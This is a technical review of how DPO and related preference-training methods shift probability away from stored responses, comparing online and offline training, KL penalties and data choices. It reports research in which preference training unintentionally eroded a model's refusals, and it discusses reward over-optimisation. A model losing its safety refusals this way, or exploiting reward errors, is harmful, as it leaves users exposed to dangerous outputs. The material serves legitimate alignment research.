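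### How both responses can fall

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the effect in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters. After DPO on about 5,000 pairs from a public dialogue dataset, preferred responses had lost an average of 11.9 nats of log-probability and rejected responses had lost 26.4, so the gap between them grew by about 14.5 nats. At β = 0.1, changes of exactly this size would lower a pair's DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.21.

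Their appendix shows how a step that reinforces the preferred response can still lower it. Write g₊ for ∇log π(preferred) and g₋ for ∇log π(rejected). A small step with learning rate η and gradient weight w changes the two log-probabilities by about

preferred: ηβw·(|g₊|² − g₊·g₋)

rejected: −ηβw·(|g₋|² − g₊·g₋).

The gap grows by ηβw·|g₊ − g₋|², which is never negative. But the log-probability of the preferred response falls whenever g₊·g₋ exceeds |g₊|². For example, if g₊ = (1, 0) and g₋ = (2, 1), the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 1 and that of the rejected response falls by 3, in units of ηβw.

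Likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response loses probability, can happen only if the gradients for the preferred and rejected responses point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. It can't happen when a policy trains on one pair and each response has its own logit, because the preferred response then always gains probability. Likelihood displacement is therefore a sign that the responses share parameters.

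When training lowers the probability of some responses, others must gain, but for long texts the gain can be negligible. A 100-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, so if training reduced its probability to zero, the other responses would gain practically nothing. The same caution applies to the fall in the stored pairs' total probability that Cho and colleagues measured. That fall still matters because the parameter changes that cause it can also move large amounts of probability between whole classes of responses, such as refusals and compliant answers.

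### Similar responses

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues trace displacement to pairs whose two responses have similar hidden representations. Chen and colleagues repeat the paper's simplest example, in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes".

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training can adjust only one number, t, and a higher t makes the model's answers more affirmative. "Yes" scores 1 on this scale, "No" scores −1 and "Never" scores −2. Before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, t multiplies them by e^t, e^(−t) and e^(−2t) respectively. Training can make "No" more likely relative to "Never" only by raising t, which also makes "Yes" more likely relative to both.

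| Answer | t = 0 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 60% | 9.8% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 30% | 0.7% |
| "Yes" (unobserved) | 10% | 89.5% |

The log-odds of "No" over "Never" have risen by 2 nats, so the DPO loss has fallen. At β = 0.1 the gradient weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.45, so training would continue. Both answers are negative, so comparing them provides no evidence about whether a negative answer is right. The comparison reflects only the small difference between them, and "Yes" lies further in the direction from "Never" to "No".

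Razin and colleagues look for such pairs using the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score, which measures how similar the model's hidden representations of the two responses are. The gradient formula above suggests why similarity matters, since the preferred response's probability falls when g₊·g₋ is large compared with |g₊|².

### Squeezing

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2025), Ren and Sutherland attribute the shift in probability to the *softmax*, the function that turns a model's logits into probabilities. As Mouiche and Bahi describe the result, lowering the probability of an already unlikely response moves probability to the response that is already most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* and show that it occurs even in logistic regression with several classes.

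A gradient step of size η against a single response with probability p lowers that response's logit by η·(1 − p) and raises every other response's logit by η times that other response's own probability. The table shows a step with η = 2.

| Response | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | +1.6 | 93.9% |
| Second | 15% | +0.3 | 4.8% |
| Third | 4.9% | +0.098 | 1.3% |
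| Rejected | 0.1% | −1.998 | 0.003% |

The rejected response started with a probability of only 0.1%, yet the most likely response gained almost 14 percentage points. Nearly all of the gain came from the second and third responses, which the step did not target.

DPO cannot have this effect if the preferred and rejected responses share one softmax, because raising the preferred response cancels the changes that lowering the rejected one makes to all the other logits. But a language model computes a new softmax for every token. Once the two responses diverge, training lowers the probability of the remaining rejected tokens in contexts that the preferred response never reaches, so nothing cancels the changes to the other logits there. Shared parameters can then spread those changes to contexts that the policy reaches more often.

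### Dispersion

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) reports that in DPO the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing those responses, and probability disperses over unseen ones. The argument starts from the derivatives of the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor of π(preferred)/π(rejected), which is 10,000 if the preferred response has a probability of 10% and the rejected one 0.001%.

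The ratio is right, but training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. The two derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are equal and opposite, each of size βw. Yan and colleagues find in their appendix that the gradients on individual tokens' logits are also similar in size. They argue that reward models don't have this imbalance, but for those models they differentiate with respect to the score. DPO's counterpart to a score is β times a log-probability, and its derivatives with respect to that quantity are just as balanced.

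As the rejected response becomes very unlikely, the weight w shrinks, so training does less to raise the probability of the preferred response. The two responses often share tokens and patterns, so lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one.

### Which responses gain

The three explanations differ on where the probability goes. In Razin and colleagues' mechanism, it shifts towards responses that lie along the direction separating the pair, and these may mean the opposite of the preferred response. In squeezing, it shifts towards the responses that were already most likely. Yan and colleagues expect it to disperse randomly over unseen responses. In the "Yes" example, the answer that gained the most probability was the least likely one at the start, which squeezing would not produce.

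Yan and colleagues tested their account in a toy model with four prompts and ten responses, of which four were preferred, four were rejected and two appeared in no pair. The policy was a small neural network. Each preferred and rejected response started with a probability of 12%, which leaves about 2% for each of the other two. The preferred responses gained probability at first but lost it later in training, and the two unseen responses gained probability.

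The unseen responses started as the least likely, so this result fits dispersion better than squeezing. But two responses are too few to show whether probability spreads randomly. The toy model was also trained on the same pairs for hundreds of epochs, whereas DPO usually makes about one pass through its data. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the toy model amplifies the effect.

Mouiche and Bahi's measurements on Pythia look more like squeezing. The model's most likely outputs gained 5.9 nats, while preferred, rejected and unrelated texts all became less likely. They define the preferred group to include rephrasings of the stored response, so its decline suggests that the probability didn't simply move to close paraphrases, although they don't report the rephrasings separately.

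They also tried to remove the suspected cause by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the response becomes unlikely. In one version, the gate is 0.5 when the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities is 10%, and falls to 0.007 as that mean approaches zero.

| | DPO | DPO with this gate |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the gap | +14.5 | +8.5 |
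| Change in preferred responses | −11.9 | +1.2 |
| Change in unrelated texts | −27.6 | −1.4 |

The comparison supports the idea that continued pressure on unlikely responses causes much of the fall. But the gate also makes the gap inside the loss grow more slowly, which keeps the push on the preferred response strong for longer. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The amount of displacement varies widely, even between models of about the same size. On the same dialogue data, the log-probability of preferred responses fell by 6.2 nats under Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 under LLaMA-7B, and on another dataset it rose by 1.1 under LLaMA-7B. The Pythia figure of 11.9 nats is also uncertain, because Mouiche and Bahi's sensitivity tests, which they say used the same training budget, show a fall of 4.8 nats under DPO.

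None of these figures shows harm. The unrelated texts were scrambled words and answers to other prompts. A model asked about horseshoes should give very little probability to advice about chicken stock, so a large fall in that probability may be an improvement.

Mouiche and Bahi compared the quality of the answers on only 30 prompts. Language-model judges saw each pair of answers twice and picked the one closer in meaning to a reference answer. The gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons. Neither percentage is possible with 60 judgements (30 prompts, each judged twice), so the reported protocol must be incomplete or wrong. Many of the small model's answers were repetitive loops under both methods.

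### A few tokens carry much of the fall

One very unlikely token can make a whole response unlikely. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and compared each token's log-probability before and after training to see how the changes were spread within responses.

Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the token that fell most in each response typically fell by about 10 nats. The researchers conclude that a small set of outlier tokens causes a significant part of likelihood displacement.

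A fall of 10 nats would take a word from a probability of 20% to about one in 110,000. We can only tell whether this does harm by looking at what replaced the word. If the model now uses a synonym, the stored response has become extremely unlikely even though the model would write nearly the same thing. If the word was "cannot" in a refusal and the model now writes "can", the same fall is a serious failure.

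Im and colleagues attribute the outliers to the factor 1/p in a token's contribution to the gradient, where p is the token's probability. They infer that a token ten million times less likely than the others would dominate. This overstates the effect, because the gradient of the probability shrinks in proportion to p. With a softmax, the gradient on a token's own logit is proportional to 1 − p. An unlikely token therefore receives about 100 times the gradient of a token with a probability of 99%, but a one-in-ten-million token receives hardly more than a one-in-a-hundred token.

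Their remedy adds a penalty of λ·(log S/S_ref)² to the loss. S is the sum of the two responses' length-normalised probabilities (the geometric means of their token probabilities), and S_ref is the same sum under the reference model. With DPO, the penalty kept preferred responses at about their original likelihood. It also made the outliers much smaller and had little effect on the other tokens.

The penalty does not conserve the pair's actual probability, although its motivation suggests that it should. If the tokens in each of two long responses have an average probability of 50%, the pair's total is 1 on the penalty's scale, but their true total is practically zero. The penalty also has no term for how probability is divided among unobserved responses. Its success is therefore better evidence about the outlier tokens than about where the lost probability went.

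### Evidence of harm

In the clearest case of harm, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests, and the refusal rate fell. Chen and colleagues describe one example, in which the prompt asks for steps a terrorist organisation could take to infiltrate a government agency. Gemma-2B-it, a small chat model from Google, refused before training and complied afterwards.

If a model that already refuses such requests writes both responses in a pair, both may be refusals. The label then ranks the two refusals but provides no evidence that refusing is better than complying. The same problem arose with "No" and "Never", where the responses were single words. If the preferred refusal is merely gentler or more helpful, training may push the policy towards still gentler or more helpful responses, which may include compliant answers.

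Razin and colleagues then removed the pairs that the CHES score marked as too similar. This worked better than keeping every pair and adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. Because filtering changes the suspected cause, similarity looks like more than a side effect of the problem. The result also suggests that keeping the stored refusals likely is not the same as keeping the model safe, since the supervised loss directly keeps them likely but protected the model less well than the filter.

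Chen and colleagues object that filtering out harmful pairs also discards useful information. That is a fair complaint about efficiency, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that training on those pairs can do damage.

### A fall that accompanied improvement

Yan and colleagues' mathematics tests suggest the opposite. They trained two Baichuan2 models, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, on pairs of solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They took the preferred solution from the larger Baichuan model in some runs and from the dataset in others. The rejected solution came from the larger Baichuan model or an earlier Qwen model.

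GPT-4 graded the trained models' solutions to 2,000 test problems and gave full marks only if both the answer and the working were correct. The table shows the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, with changes in log-probability per token.

| Preferred / rejected response written by | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 6.0% |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9% |
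| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8% |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2% |

The preferred responses became less likely in only one run, which was also the only run that improved the model. A fall of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 200-token solution. In the three runs where the preferred responses became more likely, the model ended up worse than before training. With the larger model, the preferred responses again became less likely only in the run where Baichuan wrote both solutions, and that run again scored highest on MATH.

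These runs show that a rise or fall in the probability of preferred responses is, on its own, a poor guide to whether training improved the model. They don't show that the fall caused the improvement, because the runs used different training texts.

Yan and colleagues conclude instead that the best run was the one in which the probability of rejected responses fell most slowly. For the larger model, scores across all four runs were higher the more slowly that probability fell. For the smaller model, scores in the three runs other than the best one were higher where it fell faster.

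They also tested the idea directly by giving the rejected response a smaller β than the preferred one, 0.08 instead of 0.1. This raised the larger model's full-mark rate on MATH from 29.9% to 30.1%, or about four more problems out of 2,000. When they reduced the rejected response's β further, the quality of generated poems declined.

### Why improvement can lower every stored response

Preference training is usually meant to produce better responses than those in the data. If the best answer to a prompt appears in no comparison, a policy that learns to give it must assign less probability to other responses, possibly including the preferred response in the data.

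Song and colleagues prove in Proposition 6.1 that DPO can do this when the true reward and the policy's logits depend on the same features. Some datasets that omit the best response lead DPO to a policy under which no observed response becomes more likely. The proof uses the earlier example of three responses with shared features.

In both Song and colleagues' example and the one with "Yes", three responses lie along a line, people compare two of them, and training moves probability past the preferred response to the third. The outcome is good in Song and colleagues' example because the true reward keeps rising along the line, but it is bad in the "Yes" example if "No" was the right answer.

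The proposition also requires the features of the observed responses to cover every direction in which responses can differ, though the best response itself need not appear in the data. The *leverage* of a response with feature vector φ is φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the data. If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the data, the squared error on any response is at most its leverage times ε.

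In Song and colleagues' example, the observed responses have the features (1, 0) and (½, ½), and the best response has (0, 1). If the two observed responses are equally common, each has a leverage of 2, and the best response has a leverage of 10. Extrapolation therefore magnifies errors only moderately here, since a typical error of 0.1 on the data allows an error of up to about 0.32 on the best response.

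Preference labels depend only on differences in reward, so the observed responses can cover every feature direction without determining how an unobserved response ranks. Suppose people compare responses with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an unobserved response has features (1, 1). The two observed vectors cover both directions, but adding 5 to both reward weights raises the unobserved response by 5 relative to the other two without changing the predicted preference between them. The proposition remains correct, since it is only about whether suitable datasets exist. For extrapolation to be reliable, the feature differences between compared responses must determine how the unobserved response ranks.

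Real language models also have to learn their features, and nobody can check in advance that quality is a weighted sum of them. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee correct extrapolation. Their proposition shows that displacement need not be a fault, but it is no reason to assume that a particular case is harmless.

### Why some fall is expected

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) argued in "From r to Q*" that some fall in the probability of preferred responses is a normal result of training. According to Song and colleagues, the argument assumes that preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference model's own samples. This would be roughly true if supervised fine-tuning had taught the reference model to imitate those responses.

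Under that assumption, the average change in the preferred responses' log-probability is

average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over y drawn from π_ref = −KL(π_ref‖π).

The right-hand side is the negative of the forward KL, so any change in the policy from the reference model lowers the average. This holds for a perfect RLHF optimiser as well as for DPO. In the four-response example used throughout, the RLHF optimum doubles the probability of A, but the average log-probability of samples from the reference model falls by 0.28 nats.

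Song and colleagues object that the assumption is unrealistic. If the reference model writes both responses in each pair, then preferred and rejected responses together follow its distribution. The average over both must then fall, but the preferred responses can still rise if the rejected ones fall by more. The argument therefore does not explain every fall in preferred responses.

The formula also implies that a large fall means the policy has moved far from the reference model, so the argument is reassuring only about small falls. If the formula's assumption held for Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia model, a fall of 11.9 nats would mean a forward KL of 11.9 nats, which is large.

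### Telling useful extrapolation from harmful drift

We can't tell from the stored pairs which kind of shift has occurred. The loss, the gap and both likelihoods can change in the same way whether probability moves to a better answer or to the opposite of the right one. Checking the likelihood of scrambled sentences or answers to other prompts doesn't help either, since a good policy would also make them unlikely. The probability of the model's most likely outputs can show squeezing, but not whether those outputs are good.

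The most direct test of whether the shift does harm is to sample new responses from the reference model and the trained policy on the same prompts, then have them rated by people or by a judge that did not supply the training labels, since one that did may share the labels' errors. For safety training, the test should measure the share of unsafe requests that each model refuses. Razin and colleagues' result is convincing evidence of harm because they measured this behaviour, whereas a fall in the likelihood of the refusals in the dataset could just mean that the model had found other ways to refuse.

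Sampling can miss a harmful response that has become much more likely but is still rare. Researchers can look for such changes by scoring a fixed set of texts under both models, as Mouiche and Bahi did, but the texts need to be plausible answers to the prompt. A useful set would include paraphrases of the preferred response, better answers that nobody compared, and fluent answers that are wrong or harmful. Extrapolation is useful if the better answers become more likely relative to the harmful ones, even when the stored preferred response becomes less likely.

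For outlier tokens, researchers can list which tokens gained probability in the same position. This would distinguish a change of wording from a change of meaning without any sampling. If harmful answers gain probability, retraining without the suspected pairs can show whether those pairs were responsible.

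## Whether the penalty, the data or the loss explains better results

In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a safety dataset. The model's answers were safe 55.4% of the time after DPO and 99.5% of the time after PPO. PPO penalises divergence on the policy's own samples, and Song and colleagues attribute much of RLHF's advantage to that penalty in their theoretical work. But PPO also trains on different responses, uses scores from a reward model and minimises a different loss, so this comparison alone can't show which difference made the answers safer.

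### Safety training

The dataset, SafeRLHF, has separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues marked the more helpful response in a pair as preferred if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from a model with supervised training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. They graded the results with scoring models not used in training, and measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators.

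| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after supervised training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own samples, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own samples, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
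| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after supervised training on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Supervised training on safe answers from SafeRLHF raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a better match between the model and the preference data. Part of the gain may come from a safer starting point. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a safety rate of 52.1% for what is probably the same supervised model, about 10 points above the Alpaca model.

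Removing pairs had an even larger effect, raising the safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8% with the same loss, β and reference model. A label on two unsafe responses only ranks one above the other, so training on those pairs can lead DPO to make some unsafe answers more likely. Helpfulness fell when the pairs of safe responses were removed, since only those pairs rewarded it. Much of DPO's poor headline result therefore came from the mixture of pairs. PPO was less sensitive to the mixture, with a safety rate above 92% in every version, but without either kind of pair its helpfulness fell to −8.04 and it often refused to answer.

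For the rounds on the model's own samples, Xu and colleagues generated new responses, labelled them with a learned reward model and ran DPO again. The first round beat DPO on the stored pairs by about 15 points from the same starting model, but both the responses and the source of the labels had changed. Each later round also used the latest model as its reference. If one round shifts the log-odds of a pair by 20 nats, four rounds can shift them by 80, so the final model was less tightly constrained to the original reference model. Its safety rate matched PPO's, but its answers remained far less helpful.

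### Code

The contrast was sharper on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. A 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, public tests selected 10 of them, and hidden tests checked those. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems, the PPO model 22.4% and the DPO model none. The DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments of code, as we would expect if probability had moved to responses far from the data.

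But DPO trained the model on correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset, whereas PPO trained it on test results for programs it had just written. PPO also made up to 16 passes through the problems, compared with one for DPO, and the researchers kept the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score.

Even when DPO used labelled programs from the model itself, the trained model solved only 3.2% of the problems. The researchers describe this procedure in more detail for APPS, another programming benchmark. The model wrote five programs per problem, and tests marked each as correct or incorrect. When none was correct, a solution from the dataset became the preferred response, so half of each pair still came from outside the model.

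Tuning also made a large difference to PPO. With a batch size of 64 and none of the refinements that Xu and colleagues recommend, PPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. With the refinements, the score rose to 44.4%. DPO on the model's own samples scored 34.2%, so a comparison with the unrefined PPO would have favoured DPO.

### PPO without its penalty

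In an appendix to the same paper, Xu and colleagues tested the penalty more directly by varying β for both methods and, for PPO, also setting it to zero. The dialogue scores come from a separate reward model, on which the supervised model scored 0.532. The APPS scores are the average share of problems that at least one of five programs solved.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, PPO | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
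| Dialogue, DPO | n/a | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| APPS, PPO | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| APPS, DPO | n/a | 12.56% | 12.0% | 12.32% |

On dialogue, removing the penalty reduced PPO's lead at β = 0.1 from 0.107 to 0.094, or by about an eighth. On APPS, it reduced the lead from 3.1 points to 1.0. That remaining lead is too small to interpret, because another table in the paper gives 12.8% for what appears to be the same DPO run as the 12.0% here.

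On dialogue, most of PPO's advantage came from something other than the KL term. Even without that term, the policy may not have moved freely, because PPO limits the size of each update and choosing the best checkpoint is a form of early stopping. Xu and colleagues didn't report KL values for these models, so we can't tell how far the unpenalised policy moved.

The usual theoretical guarantee doesn't explain PPO's success here either. The experiments clipped reward scores at 20 and used β = 0.1. If clipping kept scores between −20 and 20, the exact RLHF optimum could multiply a response's probability by as much as e⁴⁰⁰. The best recipe also replaced the fixed reference model with a moving average of the policy's own weights, which lets the policy move further from the supervised model. On the middle difficulty level of APPS, this replacement raised the 34-billion-parameter model's score from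 14.6% to 18.0%.

### Quality against distance from the reference model

Comparing methods at the same KL divergence removes one source of confusion, since a method can look worse merely because its settings let it move too far from the reference policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced a convenient way to do this for RLHF. They used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers and trained a second, imperfect reward model on its labels. They could then optimise against the imperfect model and check true quality with the gold-standard one.

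Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for over-optimisation in methods without a separate reward model. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, to train Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 then compared the summaries with human-written ones. Quality rose with KL and then fell. With loose constraints, quality often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data and declined while KL kept growing. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached the highest KL, and its quality began to decline almost at once.

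A formula from the earlier RLHF work fitted these curves well:

R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL,

with a and b fitted to the data. When both are positive, quality peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the match says little about whether the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

DPO, IPO and SLiC used the same stored pairs, so comparing them is a fairer test of the loss than comparing DPO with PPO. IPO usually ended at a lower KL and declined less, and with 6.9 billion parameters it hardly declined at all. SLiC did about as well as DPO. In the version that Rafailov and colleagues used, SLiC's loss on a pair stays at zero once the log-odds have shifted by 1/β, whereas IPO's rises again beyond that point. If it were enough for the loss to stop increasing the shift, SLiC should have shared IPO's advantage. IPO also reverses the excess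 when training on other pairs shifts a pair's log-odds too far, and this seems to matter, although the size of the gradients differs too.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how loosely these losses constrain unobserved responses. They also found that neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs predicted which models wrote better summaries, which fits this explanation. The hump-shaped curve is weaker evidence because RLHF produces the same shape, which is usually explained by the policy exploiting errors in the reward model. Longer text does not fully explain the decline either, since a length penalty changed the curve but did not stop the decline.

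### The same loss on stored and fresh pairs

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used one loss, IPO, and changed where the responses came from. The offline version trained on a fixed dataset. The online version sampled pairs of responses from the current policy and used a preference model to choose the better one in each pair. That model was trained on the same dataset, so the online version had no additional human judgements.

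A comparison of online and offline training measured KL from the supervised model throughout and used a separate gold-standard model to judge quality. On four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, online training generally did better at the same KL and reached a higher peak. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. Tuning doesn't explain the gap, because the offline results pooled many settings, while the online results used one set without extensive tuning.

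Tang and colleagues found that neither wider coverage in the online data nor the low quality of the stored responses convincingly explained the gap, and larger policies did not close it. Offline policies were better than online ones at distinguishing good responses from bad, but they generated worse responses. Offline training improved when the data came from a distribution close to the starting policy, a setup that resembles the first stage of an online run.

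It is tempting to conclude that fresh data matter and the penalty doesn't. But in this experiment a change of data also changes the penalty. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, build on an earlier result that shows why. Write ℓ(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and let h be the difference in ℓ between the two responses. The IPO loss is a squared distance from a target t, which expands to

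(h − t)² = h² − 2t·h + t².

The label enters only through the middle term. The h² term is a regulariser that needs no label. If the two responses are independent samples from the same source, the average gradient of h²/2 is

2·[average of ℓ·∇log π − (average of ℓ)·(average of ∇log π)].

When the policy itself generates the responses, ∇log π averages to zero and what remains is exactly twice the gradient of the reverse KL. Online IPO therefore penalises divergence on the policy's own samples, much as HyPO does, although the IPO loss has no KL term. Online DPO does approximately the same while the policy is close to the reference model.

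On stored pairs, the same term puts no direct restraint on responses outside the data.

Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that, on stored data, the regulariser actively raises the probability of responses outside the data. This claim depends on shared parameters, because if each response has its own logit, the regulariser leaves the logits of those responses unchanged. Their illustration does share parameters, since it fits a single bell-shaped distribution to a mixture of several.

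Tang and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that fresh pairs help at a given KL. But we can't use it to separate the effect of new labels on the policy's current responses from the effect of restraining the policy on those responses.

### How fresh the samples need to be

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the age of the samples more finely. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses from a copy of the model and updated the copy at different intervals. A public reward model chose the best and worst responses to each chat prompt, and a program checked the mathematics answers. The chat and mathematics scores below come from separately trained models.

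| Update of the copy that writes the responses | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3% | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| DPO, never | 53.2% | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| DPO, every 100 steps | n/a | n/a | 58.9% |
| DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| DPO, every 5 steps | 78.7% | 58.5% | n/a |
| DPO, every step | 83.1% | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO, every step | 75.2% | 59.1% | 58.1% |

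The chat runs are unusually well controlled because only the age of the responses differed. Every DPO run used the same starting model, reward model, fixed reference model and β of 0.01, and even the offline run trained on the model's own early responses. In Xu and colleagues' first round, the labels had changed along with the responses. Fresh responses still raised the AlpacaEval score by about 30 points with an older GPT-4 model as the judge, and by about 22 with GPT-4o.

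Several features of the set-up probably enlarge this gap. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts and lasted up to 1,500 steps of 32 prompts each, or 48 passes through the prompts. In every pass, the offline run trained on responses from the starting model. The reward model also gave higher scores to long answers, and responses grew longer in online training, although the researchers chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted score and the benchmark corrects for length. They did not report KL divergence, so some of the gap could reflect differences in how far the models moved from the reference model.

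The mathematics runs are harder to interpret because the reference model was updated whenever the copy was, except in the offline run. With a fixed reference, online DPO became unstable on mathematics and its answers sometimes collapsed to very short ones. Updating the reference weakens the tie to the original model, as it did in Xu and colleagues' PPO recipe, and it helped in both cases.

The loss made much less difference than the age of the samples. GRPO and online DPO were within a point of each other on Math500. On chat, online DPO led by 8 points on AlpacaEval with one judge and by 5 with the other, but which method scored higher on Arena-Hard depended on the judge. GRPO also used a smaller β, so the differences aren't due to the loss alone.

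These results supersede the pessimistic reading of Xu and colleagues' code experiments, in which DPO failed even with nearly perfect labels on the model's own samples. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped problems for which the model produced no correct answer, or no incorrect one, so both responses in every pair came from the model. They also updated the model far more often than a few rounds of iterative DPO would. Adding a supervised loss did not help, and they suggest this is because preferred responses did not lose much probability without it.

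### Reweighting stored pairs

Sampling from the policy is expensive, and Nguyen and colleagues tried to imitate it with stored data. *Importance sampling* estimates an average under one distribution from samples of another by giving more weight to samples that the first distribution favours. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

w = [π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)] × [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)].

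The weight w is capped because a few very large values could otherwise dominate training. The printed formula takes the larger of w and the limit, but a cap requires the smaller. In theory, without the cap and with enough pairs from the reference model, the weighted loss has the same average as the online DPO loss.

One experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to summarise Reddit posts, using a gold-standard reward model to label the pairs and judge the results. Every method used the same pairs, labels and reference model, and the experiment also measured KL. At β = 0.01, the performance of DPO and most of its regularised variants peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. χPO and IS-DPO resisted the decline. IS-DPO settled at a KL of roughly 30 nats (a √KL of about 5.5).

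However, weighting cannot add a response that is missing from the data, so if D appears in no pair, IS-DPO has no more information about it than DPO. IS-DPO instead protects the policy by reducing the weight of pairs whose responses have become less likely. When the log-probability of each stored response falls by 3 nats, the pair's weight falls to e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%, and the pair contributes almost nothing. Nguyen and colleagues saw the average ratio of policy to reference probability fall during training and compare the effect to early stopping.

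Early stopping isn't the full explanation, because at β = 0.1 IS-DPO moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still scored higher. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 judged IS-DPO's answers better than the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. On AlpacaEval 2, χPO led with 6.85%, and IS-DPO's 6.33% was only slightly above DPO's 5.81%.

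The experiment shows that over-optimisation on stored pairs can be reduced without new responses, new labels or an explicit KL penalty. Some of the benefit of online training may therefore come from no longer training on responses that the policy has become unlikely to produce.

### The quality of the preferred responses

A better dataset can also improve results when the penalty and the age of the samples stay the same. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, ranked five responses to each prompt with a reward model and built datasets from different combinations of them. They ran DPO on each dataset, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model that scored 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.

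The model reached 36.5% after training on UltraFeedback prompts with the best response as the preferred one and the worst as the rejected one. It reached only 25.8% when the second-worst response replaced the best as the preferred one, but still reached 33.6% when the second-best response replaced the worst as the rejected one.

Better preferred responses usually also widen the quality gap between preferred and rejected responses, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical preferred responses added 0.8 to 1.4.

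They also derived the policy that minimises the DPO loss when preferred and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·[π_w(y)/π_l(y)]^(1/β).

This makes DPO depend on which responses are more common among the preferred ones than among the rejected ones. For a response that appears in neither group, the fraction is 0/0, so the formula doesn't determine its probability. Another of their theorems wrongly states that gradient descent doesn't change the probability of such a response. Even when each response has its own logit, rescaling still changes the probability, as it did for C in the four-response example.

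A more useful test for explaining online results kept the preferred responses fixed and used the current policy to generate the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that, for small β, this is nearly the same as supervised training on the preferred responses with a weak reverse-KL penalty. This is again because ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so if every fresh sample counts as rejected, whether good or bad, the gradient terms that lower their probabilities cancel on average.

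| Training on the best responses | AlpacaEval 2, Open Assistant 2 prompts | AlpacaEval 2, UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 18.7% | 35.8% |
| DPO, worst stored response rejected | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| DPO, policy's own response rejected | 19.0% | 37.6% |

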